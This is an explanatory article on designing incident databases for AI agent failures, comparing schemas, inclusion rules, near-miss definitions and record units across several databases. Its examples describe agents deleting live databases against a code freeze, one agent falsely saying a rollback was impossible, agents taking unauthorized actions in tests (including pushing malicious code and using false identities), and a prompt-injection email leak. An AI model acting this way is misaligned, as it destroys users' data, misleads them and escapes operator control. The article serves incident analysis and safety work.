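# Designing Incident Databases for Failures of AI Agents

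## What is an AI agent incident database?

An AI agent incident database is a collection of records about events in which an AI agent caused harm, nearly did, or was found to be capable of it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, permissions or other systems, with limited human direction. It may edit code, send email, run commands on a server or change a customer's account. Databases devoted to agents are newer than those that cover AI failures in general, such as the AI Incident Database. Their builders have to decide which events to include, what a single entry represents and which facts each entry must contain.

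At least three databases have an entry on the same event from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit's customers make software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibits changes to the live system. Fortune (2025), drawing on his social media posts, reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Its replies then stated that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards.

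Someone designing safeguards for coding agents learns little from that. According to the affected company's own account, on SaaStr, the freeze consisted of instructions typed to the agent, eleven of them in capitals, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. Fortune's description of the freeze as a protective measure "intended to prevent any changes to production systems" makes it sound like a technical restriction. Probably the most useful fact in the SaaStr account is that development work and the live service ran on one database, to which the agent had direct access, and that Lemkin's team had not realised this. The remedy is to change the agent's permissions. Replit's documentation now describes separate development and live databases, with the agent reading live data through a read-only copy.

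Other details suggest other remedies. SaaStr reported that the agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation on backups, while The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr named the language model behind the agent or printed the commands it ran. The only explanation for the commands comes from the agent's own output, which mentioned panic at empty query results. This is weak evidence because the agent had also produced a false statement about rollback.

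### The basic terms

An *incident* is a specific event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also includes alleged harm, and does not count a system as implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the sole cause. A *hazard*, called an *issue* in the AI Incident Database, is a weakness or danger that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. For instance, a paper might show that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. A *near miss* is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. Databases differ on which near misses qualify. Atherton and McGregor accept one only if something outside the system prevented the harm, rather than the system's own safeguard working as designed.

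Some operators use "incident" more broadly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. No customer is known to have been harmed. The registry labels the event a demonstrated capability, not realized harm, but gives it a numbered record like any other.

A *report* is a source document about an event, such as an article, a court filing or a company disclosure. A *record* is the database's own entry for one event, which editors write from one or more reports. For example, the AI Incident Database stores The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) as Report 5578 and attaches it, with four other articles, to one record, *Incident 1152*. Counting articles instead of records would therefore count the Replit deletion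 five times.

The *schema* defines which fields a record has and what kinds of value each may take. Some fields hold free text in the coder's own words, such as the description of about 500 characters that Atherton and McGregor ask for. Others take their value from a *fixed list*. For autonomy, Kumar and colleagues allow four values: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. They classified the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a coding task the user had given it.

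It is hard to settle whether a system is an agent because companies sell so many products under that name. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to apply the tag "AI agent systems" only when a source shows that the system carried out several steps with real consequences, using tools, permissions, outside systems or delegated authority. Access to tools is not enough, and neither is the word "agentic" in a product's marketing. The Replit agent clearly meets these criteria, but a chatbot that looks up one web page and misquotes it does not. They also tell editors to describe the authority that the system exercised, such as deleting files, sending messages or initiating transactions.

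The rule keeps advertising out of the data, but an editor can apply it only where a source describes what the system did, step by step or nearly so. If a journalist writes only that "an AI" deleted some files, the event may well have involved an agent and still not get the tag.

### Why agents strain older schemas

Many AI failures can be recorded as one input and one output, such as a question and a false answer. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to identify how agent failures differ. Their first point is that an agent's failure develops over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and exchanges with its surroundings. In the Replit case, the sequence ran from empty query results to destructive commands to a false statement about recovery. Someone classifying the incident with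 only one field for "failure" would have to choose among them. Because an agent combines tools and data sources while it runs, the conditions for the failure may never have existed during testing.

The second difficulty is that agents have tools and credentials. An agent can change the operating system and the services it connects to, so the damage depends as much on its permissions as on the model's output. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident records to distinguish the tools an agent could use from those it did use. They compare agents to phone apps, which often request more permissions than they need. They also want records to show which identity the agent used for each tool call. An agent may act with the permissions of the user who set the task or through its own account. Without knowing which, an investigator cannot tell whether an account was badly configured or an access control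 was circumvented.

An agent may also contain several models. One model can hand parts of a task to others, while others retrieve documents or check outputs, and each may perform as expected while their interaction causes harm. Responsibility becomes hard to record even in much simpler systems. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and its backups in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, the agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, another company's coding tool. A schema with only one developer field would omit either the firm that trained the model or the firm that connected it to the customer's systems.

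Incident 1152 shows how much an older classification scheme can miss. Besides its own fields, the record has machine-assigned labels from a risk taxonomy devised by MIT researchers. They classify the event as caused by the AI, unintentional, occurring after deployment, and resulting from a lack of capability or robustness. These labels are defensible, but the same four would fit a chatbot that gave someone bad tax advice, and none of them records that a shared database was involved.

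Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that none of these features is unique to agents, though each is much more pronounced in them. They write about attacks on agents rather than accidents like the Replit deletion, but they think their way of describing an agent could work for both. They recommend expanding the existing reporting schemes, which seems right because differences of degree can be recorded by adding fields and hardly require a separate science of agent failure.

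Adding fields to an incident database does not ensure that the information to fill them is available. Kumar and colleagues found that the general databases did not consistently require an agent's role, autonomy, tool capability, trigger and safeguard outcome together with source evidence, so they built a schema that does. Its field for tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 of their records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives one reason for such gaps, which is that contributions to the current databases are voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before it acts.

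### The main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles and public documents, and editors turn them into records. The Collaborative aims to prevent repeated failures. It does not adjudicate the database's contents, which Atherton and McGregor describe as publicly documented allegations.

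The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically collects and classifies news stories from around the world. Its entries include summaries labelled as machine-written and a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. The OECD also wrote a widely used definition of an AI incident and proposed a common reporting framework, so it has a stake in seeing its own categories adopted.

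AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent initiative whose editors select cases by hand from public sources. They include controversies as well as incidents, and cases involving automated systems that are not AI in any strong sense.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, made by the research group MIT FutureTech, relabels the AIID's records by cause, risk domain and severity of harm. The new labels make it useful for research, but it gathers no events of its own, so it lacks any that the AIID missed. Its makers have a scholarly interest in showing that MIT's risk taxonomy works on real cases.

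The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports and older incident databases, and required a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation for every record. The paper lists their affiliation as Anaconda, while the registry's website belongs to Enkrypt AI. They state that their employer sells agent-security products, which creates a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the records. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running at the time of the paper.

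Manifold Security, which publishes the Agent Incident Ledger, is also a vendor. A company that sells protection for agents benefits when agent failures look common, so the ledger's selection of events and its borderline coding decisions are worth checking, though this interest does not make the records false.

The Replit deletion gives a sense of how far the entries diverge on one well-publicised event:

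| Scheme | How it describes the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident of 18 July 2025, tagged as an AI agent system, with "significant data loss" |
| MIT taxonomy, on the same AIID record | AI system safety, failures and limitations; unintentional; after deployment |
| OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) | Incident with economic or property harm and reputational harm, and "permanent data loss" |
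| Kumar and colleagues | Realized harm by a semi-autonomous agent |

The word "permanent" is wrong if SaaStr and Fortune are right that Lemkin got the data back. The OECD's entry is dated 19 July, and Fortune reported the recovery on 23 July, so a machine summarising the early news coverage may have had little information to correct the error. "Realized harm" is still a fair label because a real company lost the use of its live data and had to restore it.

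### Who uses the records

Agent Incident Registry (2026) describes four audiences: security and safety teams, standards bodies and researchers, regulators and insurers, and journalists and the general public. Test designers should count as a fifth, since Kumar and colleagues wrote their paper largely for them.

A safety engineer protecting a coding agent wants to know what triggered an event, what the agent could access, and whether a safeguard was in place and worked. An attack that a researcher has demonstrated on a live product is nearly as useful to the engineer as one with a victim. A test designer looks for situations that existing tests leave out. Each of the 1,054 agent test cases in InjecAgent begins with an instruction that an attacker has planted, so a coding agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a code freeze. In AIR, 92 records involve no attacker.

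Regulators first want to know what harm occurred and who was responsible. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must report a serious incident only if harm has occurred, so the duty doesn't cover a compromised agent that has caused none. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers were also asked for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, which engineers want too. Researchers care most that coders apply labels consistently across hundreds of records, even if the labels are coarse.

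These needs conflict in the design of the reporting form. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for message histories, tool calls, memory contents and the identities behind each action, all of which are needed to reconstruct a failure. But they also advise that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a fair number of cases, because a detailed account can expose personal data or trade secrets. A long form also takes time to fill in, so some people will not report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail according to whether the report is for public release, for reproducing the event or for use in court.

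## Which events belong in the database, and what counts as one incident?

An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) asks five questions before creating an incident record. Was there a specific event, or a traceable series of events? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did that system help cause what happened? Was anyone or anything in particular harmed, or credibly close to being harmed? Does at least one source support the essential facts, so that the editor can state any remaining doubt without speculating? According to Atherton and McGregor, a forecast or a general complaint about chatbots is usually left out because it describes no event. Thousands of reports that a chatbot is offline do describe an event, but they are usually left out too unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

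The harm need not be severe. A corrected court filing may qualify, and so may brief damage to someone's reputation. Editors should exclude ordinary frustrations, such as a product failing to answer a user.

Atherton and McGregor answer the third question with a but-for test, which excludes an event if much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. In one of their examples, a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of conventional access controls. This is excluded because AI was the programme's purpose but did not cause the exposure. The Replit deletion easily passes the test because, although the shared database made the loss possible, it would not have happened without the agent's commands.

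The but-for test is harder to apply when someone uses an agent for work a person could have done by hand. Suppose a thief has an agent search a stolen mailbox for passwords, then empties the victim's bank account. Without the agent, the thief might have read the emails himself and emptied the same account a few days later. The agent looks unnecessary if the editor describes the harm as one emptied account, but not if the agent searched two hundred mailboxes in an afternoon and the editor describes the harm as two hundred emptied accounts. Atherton and McGregor count malicious use as a way for AI to be implicated, and they allow a short editor's note where AI involvement is in dispute. That note seems a good place to record a borderline but-for judgement, since a later editor could not otherwise reconstruct the comparison.

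### Demonstrations without a victim

Researchers often find a weakness in an agent before anyone can show that an attacker has used it. For example, in the June 2025 EchoLeak demonstration, a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. According to Kumar and colleagues, the user did not have to click anything in the email. Copilot retrieved the email automatically during an interaction the user had started.

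EchoLeak passes four of AIID's five questions. The demonstration was a specific event, the system was Copilot, the email would have done nothing without Copilot, and the researchers published their evidence. It fails the question about harm because nobody has documented a customer losing data. It also doesn't qualify under the near-harm rule, which covers an attempted exploit only if a real target entered a documented chain of events in which harm was credible, and no such target is known. Atherton and McGregor presume that a proof of concept like this is an issue, their word for a hazard. That presumption would no longer hold if a source documented an attack on a real company.

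The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), by contrast, includes EchoLeak and labels it as demonstrated capability. Kumar and colleagues count an incident as realized harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence, and a proof of concept that works on a live product does not meet that rule on its own. They applied the rule to EchoLeak even though the academic paper about it has "real-world" in its title.

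This choice affects more than half of the registry. Of its 487 records, 199 are vulnerability disclosures and 86 are research demonstrations, and only five of these 285 involve realized harm. AIID's presumption would keep nearly all the others out of its incident collection. This prevents AIID's incident count from rising just because researchers publish more attacks. But engineers would want to know about EchoLeak whether or not it had a victim. AIID can still store the paper as an issue, but issues don't get incident records, which have standard fields for developer, deployer and affected party, so they are harder to compare with other cases. For agents, AIR's approach seems better, provided that anyone counting the records counts the two labels separately.

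The five exceptions show why AIR records the outcome separately from how an event became public, since a single "research" category would have hidden them. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In another, 11,908 exposed credentials worked, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace them. Kumar and colleagues also label as realized a demonstration with more than 30,000 genuine downloads and use in company repositories. That label is more debatable, because a download is weaker evidence of a consequence than code running on someone's computer.

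In other respects, AIR is narrower than AIID. Every record must involve at least one mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use, document retrieval or delegated authority. This rule excludes deepfakes, audits of biased outputs and disputes over training data. It also excludes text-only jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) unless a concrete security or safety control failed. AIID would accept a deepfake that someone used in a scam.

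AIR does not require an agent to have acted. The agent acted in 380 records. In another 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a researcher only elicited a response. Someone who wants only agent failures therefore has to filter out more than a fifth of the catalog. EchoLeak would remain, because Kumar and colleagues count an automatic request as the agent's action when no human choice comes between the trigger and the request.

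### Deliberate attacks and control incidents

Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger leaves out deliberate attacks. This rule allows the Replit deletion, because no attacker was involved, but would exclude EchoLeak no matter how many customers had lost data. Such a list is useful for learning how agents go wrong in ordinary work, though it omits many of the events that a security team would look for first.

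In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar line. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Although SI stands for super intelligence, the agencies describe an SI agent mostly by its function, as an SI system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own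 towards a specified goal. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that deployers may also find the practices applicable.

The definition fits the Replit deletion fairly well if Lemkin counts as the operator. He had imposed an explicit policy, the code freeze, and nobody told the agent to delete anything. But the definition does not mention harm. If the agent had broken the freeze by altering a live table that nobody used, there would probably have been no harm to record in AIID, but the agencies' definition could still apply if the change was significant.

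Coders would need to agree on what "significant" means, but "implicit" will probably be harder to apply, because they must work out which limits the operator had in mind but never wrote down. Their main source will often be the operator, who may have reason after an embarrassing event to describe those limits as clearer than they were. "Uninstructed" can also be hard to judge when a user's request is vague. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a database and it deletes old customer accounts, it may be unclear whether the request covered the deletion.

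The agencies also had to separate their new category, the control incident, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. The two can overlap, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's server, but unauthorized payments or messages to outsiders can be control incidents without any break-in. Actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, count as instructed and fall outside the definition, so EchoLeak is not a control incident. The actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor also count as instructed and are excluded.

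A co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, objected to that exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He called it a blind spot for the security chiefs of companies that agents might harm. His firm has a commercial interest in how companies respond to such risks, but his objection holds for anyone harmed, since a leak does the same damage whoever caused it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, defends the distinction because different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike.

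Both points are reasonable, but excluding attacks is also difficult for an incident database because the cause is often unknown when an incident is first reported. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, investigators may need weeks of log analysis to find out whether the agent had read a planted instruction. A database that excludes attacks would have to add or withdraw the record as they learned more. It is simpler to admit the event either way and record in a field whether an attacker was involved, as AIR does. The agencies can use a narrower definition because they were setting the scope of their guidance, not building an archive.

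### When a safeguard works

Atherton and McGregor's rule on near misses has some odd results because it depends on what prevented the harm. AIID can record a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a live database. The event qualifies if a colleague happens to be watching and kills the connection, but probably not if the platform's permission check refuses the command, even though the agent behaved identically. Attacks can also qualify when they fail because of an unsuccessful step or an unrelated circumstance, so an attack that fails because of a typing error can be recorded as a near miss, while one stopped by a working filter would not be.

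There are good reasons for the rule. A large company's filters may block thousands of suspicious requests a day, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors against treating every blocked probe as near harm. One can also argue that nothing failed when a permission check stops an action, since designers add the check because they expect the model to make mistakes sometimes. Companies that sell safeguards would also have a strong incentive to report their successes, and outsiders could not easily check those reports.

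The main drawback of leaving blocked events out of the incident collection is that it will contain many safeguards that failed or were missing and very few that worked. An engineer choosing between a permission check and a human approval step cannot learn much from it. Blocked events also provide information about the agent. If a permission check has blocked three attempts by an agent to delete live data, another customer who runs the same agent without the check would want to know.

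"Built-in" is also hard to define for an agent, because AIID's broad definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows. Some coding agents ask a person to approve each consequential command. If that person rejects a deletion, the guide would allow one editor to call the rejection an outside intervention, like the worker cutting the power, and another to say that the approval step was part of the system and worked as designed. Human approval is common, and it falls between the clear cases of the bystander and the permission check.

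The agencies' document uses "near miss" differently. According to National Law Review, an SI control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Since a control incident requires only a breach of the operator's limits, a near miss is an event close to a breach, and even the breach may be some distance from harm. If an agent gets past its limits and is stopped before it hurts anyone, the event is a control incident for the agencies and at most a near harm for AIID. If the agent's own permission check stops it at the boundary, the event could be a near miss for the agencies and not count for AIID. Adding up "near misses" from both sources would therefore mix two different kinds of event.

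AIR is more permissive, because Kumar and colleagues accept failed attacks and accidents that caused no harm, and mark them as unrealized. Of the registry's 110 records of attacks or attempts observed in use, 18 are unrealized, as are five of its 92 records of failures without an attacker. These numbers are small, probably because companies seldom announce that a control worked. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any control performed. Changing the inclusion rule would therefore not be enough to fill a database with examples of working safeguards.

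A reasonable compromise would be to admit a blocked event only if the agent or attacker attempted an action that would clearly have caused harm and a source documents what stopped it. The database could then label the event as contained and leave it out of the incident total. This would exclude routine filtering but keep the cases engineers could learn from. Editors would also no longer have to decide whether a human approver is part of the system.

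### Merging and splitting

Once an event qualifies, the editor must decide whether it needs its own record. AIID's basic rule is that later developments belong to the original incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator opens an investigation months later, the editor adds the notice of investigation to the same record as a report or a response. The same rule covers lawsuits, recalls, apologies and newly discovered victims. Without it, an event in a country with active courts and newspapers would produce more incident records than an identical event elsewhere.

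AIID links separate but similar events in two ways. A *variant* involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Editors usually group it with that incident, but they may create a new record if grouping would obscure different actors, places or responses. A *related incident* has its own record and shares something meaningful with another incident, such as an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit, but does not meet all the criteria for a variant. If Replit's agent had deleted a second customer's database in the same way a week later, the second deletion would have been a variant. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 was similar in cause and harm but involved a different coding tool, so it needs its own record and perhaps a link to the Replit incident.

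The term "same system" is imprecise for agents because a company can replace the language model, add tools or change permissions while keeping the product's name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. An agent may change that much in a few months. They recommend a related-incident link when the system is unknown in either event, and this is also the more cautious choice when nobody knows which version was involved.

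Campaigns raise the opposite problem, because one operation may contain hundreds of acts. AIID can record a coordinated campaign as a single incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if, for example, people would want to look up its date, victim or consequence separately. The editor then links the two as related incidents, and one report may support both. Editors should not create a record for every post, transaction or target. This arrangement makes records easier to find, but anyone who counts incidents will count part of the campaign twice unless they check the links.

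AIR's unit is looser, since a record can stand for an event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A malware campaign with many malicious files gets one record, however many people downloaded them. Kumar and colleagues separate a vulnerability from its later exploitation only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of realized harm. If someone discovered that criminals had used EchoLeak against a bank, AIR would have two records, one demonstrated and one realized, and AIID would have one incident where it now has none.

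Kumar and colleagues' search produced 602 candidates, which they then checked for duplicates. They linked candidates that shared an exact identifier, a source or a quotation, matched on vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link and removed 115 duplicates, leaving the 487 records. The team quarantined another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source for them, and excluded them from all statistics.

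The human review matters because each clue can mislead. "AI coding agent deletes production database" would be a fair title for both the Replit and the PocketOS events, which happened nine months apart. Conversely, a program that required identical dates would count the Replit deletion twice, because AIID dates it to 18 July and the OECD's entry is dated 19 July. A wrong merge is probably worse than a missed duplicate, since it hides a real event and leaves no second record that might reveal the mistake. AIR limits the damage by recording each merge decision and which candidates went into which record. It also never reassigns an identifier. AIID redirects a retired incident number to the record that replaced it, so old citations still work.

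### One event, ten or nineteen

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to Eurasia Review, the institute reported on 4 August that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unauthorized actions affecting real online projects or people. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. The institute's investigators found no resulting harm.

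Some of this would probably qualify for AIID. AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, but these actions reached outsiders. The maintainer was independent of the agent, so his refusal seems to be the kind of outside intervention that qualifies an event as a near harm. The other actions would need their own evidence of a credible path to harm. AIR could include the whole episode as unrealized. The episode also closely resembles a typical control incident, because the agents went beyond the intended task without direction from an outside attacker.

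How many records it should produce is another matter:

| What one record stands for | Number of records |
|---|---|
| The whole round of tests | 1 |
| The round of tests, plus the attempt on the open-source project | 2 |
| A run with unauthorized activity | 10 |
| An unauthorized action | 19 |

Under AIR's rules, the events probably belong in one record, since the institute disclosed them together and they arose from the same exercise. Under AIID's rules, an editor could justify one record or two. The attempt on the open-source project has an identifiable target and outcome, so it is worth finding separately. The tests were a bounded episode, though the runs were not a coordinated campaign in the usual sense.

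Ten records would suit a researcher who studies how agents behave under test, because each run is a fresh attempt at the task. Ten is also the only count in the table with a matching denominator, 122 runs, which gives a rate of about 8%. That rate applies to these tests, not to products on sale, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards.

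Recording each of the nineteen actions separately would preserve the most detail, but the actions within a run are not independent. The agent that tried to get its code accepted also used false identities to pressure the maintainer. An annotator might list the submission and each message as separate actions, though they were all part of one attempt. These tests, which did no known harm, would then have nineteen records, while the Replit deletion would have one.

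A general database should probably have one record for the tests, with the numbers 122, 10 and 19 in separate fields. Users could then recount by run or by action, and the editor wouldn't have to guess which count they need. The editor can fill in all three fields only if the source reports all three numbers, as AISI did. If a source reports only "several" unauthorized actions, the editor should record the number as unknown. The attempt on the open-source project could have a linked record if the database follows AIID's practice.

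Incident totals from different authors are hard to interpret without a stated unit. The Mitiga co-founder wrote in TechRadar that four AI companies had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents during training or testing between July and October 2026. His own tally, from company reports and other documented instances, was over 80. The gap could come from events the companies had not disclosed, or from counting several instances within one account. For example, his list of victims includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed the same malicious package, which could count as one event by package or 15 by affected system.

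## What should a record say about the agent?

Three groups of researchers have published lists of the facts an incident record should contain about an agent, and the lists differ because their uses differ. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, is for investigators who want to know why an agent failed. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote theirs for security teams, which need to trace how an attacker got in. Kumar and colleagues designed the fields of the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) for comparing hundreds of events using only public sources.

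### Explaining why an agent failed

Ezell and his co-authors borrowed their approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions in which it happened, and from there to supervision and company policy. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and users.
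- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled the task. It may have failed to notice information, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly.

The word "cognitive" describes visible behaviour here and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. In one example, a coding assistant has to add card payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (noticing), or fail to grasp that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer one is available (deciding), or leave out the error handling (carrying out).

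One event usually has several kinds of cause. In the Replit case, the agent's direct access to live data was a contextual factor, and its lack of access to the backup documentation was probably a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. According to SaaStr, the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work with the agent, so the instruction to freeze changes may have dropped out of the text the model was processing. Or the model may have had the instruction but misjudged the command. Analytics India Magazine reported that the agent's output described assuming the change would be safe. The model could also have interpreted both the instruction and the command correctly and issued the command anyway. Repeating the instruction might fix the first problem but would do little to prevent the third.

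The same uncertainty affects a case from February 2026. An agent called OpenClaw deleted many emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, who had told it not to act. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate such events, notes that the most-cited cause is context compaction, the shortening of earlier conversation to make room for more. That explanation is the operator's reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it.

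To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. They say that a user's prompt or a retrieved web page can reveal contextual factors, and a log of changes to the system can reveal system factors. The model's reasoning text, responses and actions can reveal all three kinds, though the reasoning text does not always match the process that led to the action.

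An analysis of EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot, used public information to establish that Copilot's scaffolding had not filtered out the malicious email or blocked the leak. But that information was not enough to determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had distinguished them and followed the commands anyway.

An incident report should give the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers should keep the complete logs for investigators who ask, along with details such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. A public database therefore doesn't need the full logs, but it should note whether anyone has preserved them. For at least part of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so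 an investigator who asked two months after an incident might have found nothing.

### Tracing an attack

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements to record for security incidents. Many, including message histories, reasoning text and tool calls, overlap with the earlier framework. The main additions concern memory, delegation and communication between agents.

A record should cover the agent's memory because an attack and its effect can be months apart. Suppose an attacker plants a false supplier address in an agent's memory in March, and the agent sends a payment there in October. A log of the October session would show the agent following its own notes. Tracing the payment back to the attacker would require a record of what the agent wrote to memory and when. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which would not be long enough here. It also does not specify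 fields for memory, tool calls or delegation.

A *delegation chain* shows who started a task and how it passed from one agent to the next. If a user asks one agent to clean up an account and a second agent deletes the wrong files, the mistake may lie in the user's request, in the first agent's instructions to the second, or in the second agent's work. The record also includes the account each agent used.

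*Trust boundaries* separate the parts of a system that may give instructions from those that should only supply data. EchoLeak crossed such a boundary because a stranger's email acted as a command. It is less clear whether a dangerous instruction from an authenticated user crosses one, since some security models treat obeying that user as normal operation. Unless the record states where the boundary lay, two people classifying such a case could agree on every fact and still disagree on whether it was a security incident.

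For a system with several agents, the record should list the planned arrangement of agents, the arrangement that actually ran, and the messages the agents exchanged. The two arrangements can differ because a coordinating agent may choose its helpers while it works. The messages matter because malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent through ordinary communication.

A complete log can still be hard to use. It may show that a browser agent clicked a certain region of a page, when the reader needs to know that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and regard it as an open problem. A person or program has to work out what the clicks meant, and can get it wrong.

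The list suits a company's internal investigation better than a public database. It includes authentication tokens, for example, and publishing a working token would create a new security breach. A public record could give the type of credential the agent used but omit the credential itself. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose, but they don't settle what that part should include. Their list also comes from expert judgement, so it does not show how often anyone could fill in each element.

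### Comparing many events

Kumar and colleagues chose fields that a coder can try to fill from a published source. One group describes the system: the surface involved (such as a coding agent, a browser agent or a memory store), the agent's autonomy and capabilities, the target and the vendor. Another describes the event's attack pathway, causal role and consequences. A third covers the response, including any safeguard, whether something bypassed it, and what the company changed afterwards. A separate field records whether harm occurred.

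AIR has no field for why the model erred, which seems sensible because public sources could seldom support an answer. Its other fields still distinguish events that a headline would describe the same way. For example, AIR codes the agent as having acted in both EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, but the records differ in pathway, autonomy and outcome.

AIR's autonomy scale has four levels. Kumar and colleagues illustrate three of them with borderline cases and define the other by a rule. The counts below cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted.

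| Level | Boundary example or rule | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | EchoLeak: Copilot fetched the email automatically, but during a request from the user, and had no continuing task of its own | 83 |
| Approval-gated copilot | A person must confirm a consequential action or a connection to a tool | 25 |
| Semi-autonomous | Replit: several consequential commands without approval for each, within a task the user had delegated | 169 |
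| Fully autonomous | Remoteli posting bot: a continuous loop chose and published text with no human check at the time | 59 |

Autonomy levels do not measure sophistication or danger. A simple bot can be fully autonomous if nobody checks its posts, and an assistant with little autonomy can still leak every confidential file it has access to.

### What the agent could do and what it did

Coders at AIR record the highest level of independence the agent showed in the event, regardless of how the product is advertised. The same product can therefore be classified as an approval-gated copilot in one record and as semi-autonomous in another. Pustozerova and colleagues want a second value for the autonomy the design allowed, and note that this may vary with the tool or the type of action. For example, an agent might be free to edit test files but need approval to publish them.

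A record is more useful if it includes both the level of autonomy the agent's design allowed and the level the agent exercised. If an agent acted alone because its design let it, the company can add an approval step. If the design required approval and the agent acted alone anyway, the approval step failed and someone has to find out how. These two events would look identical in a record that included only the level exercised.

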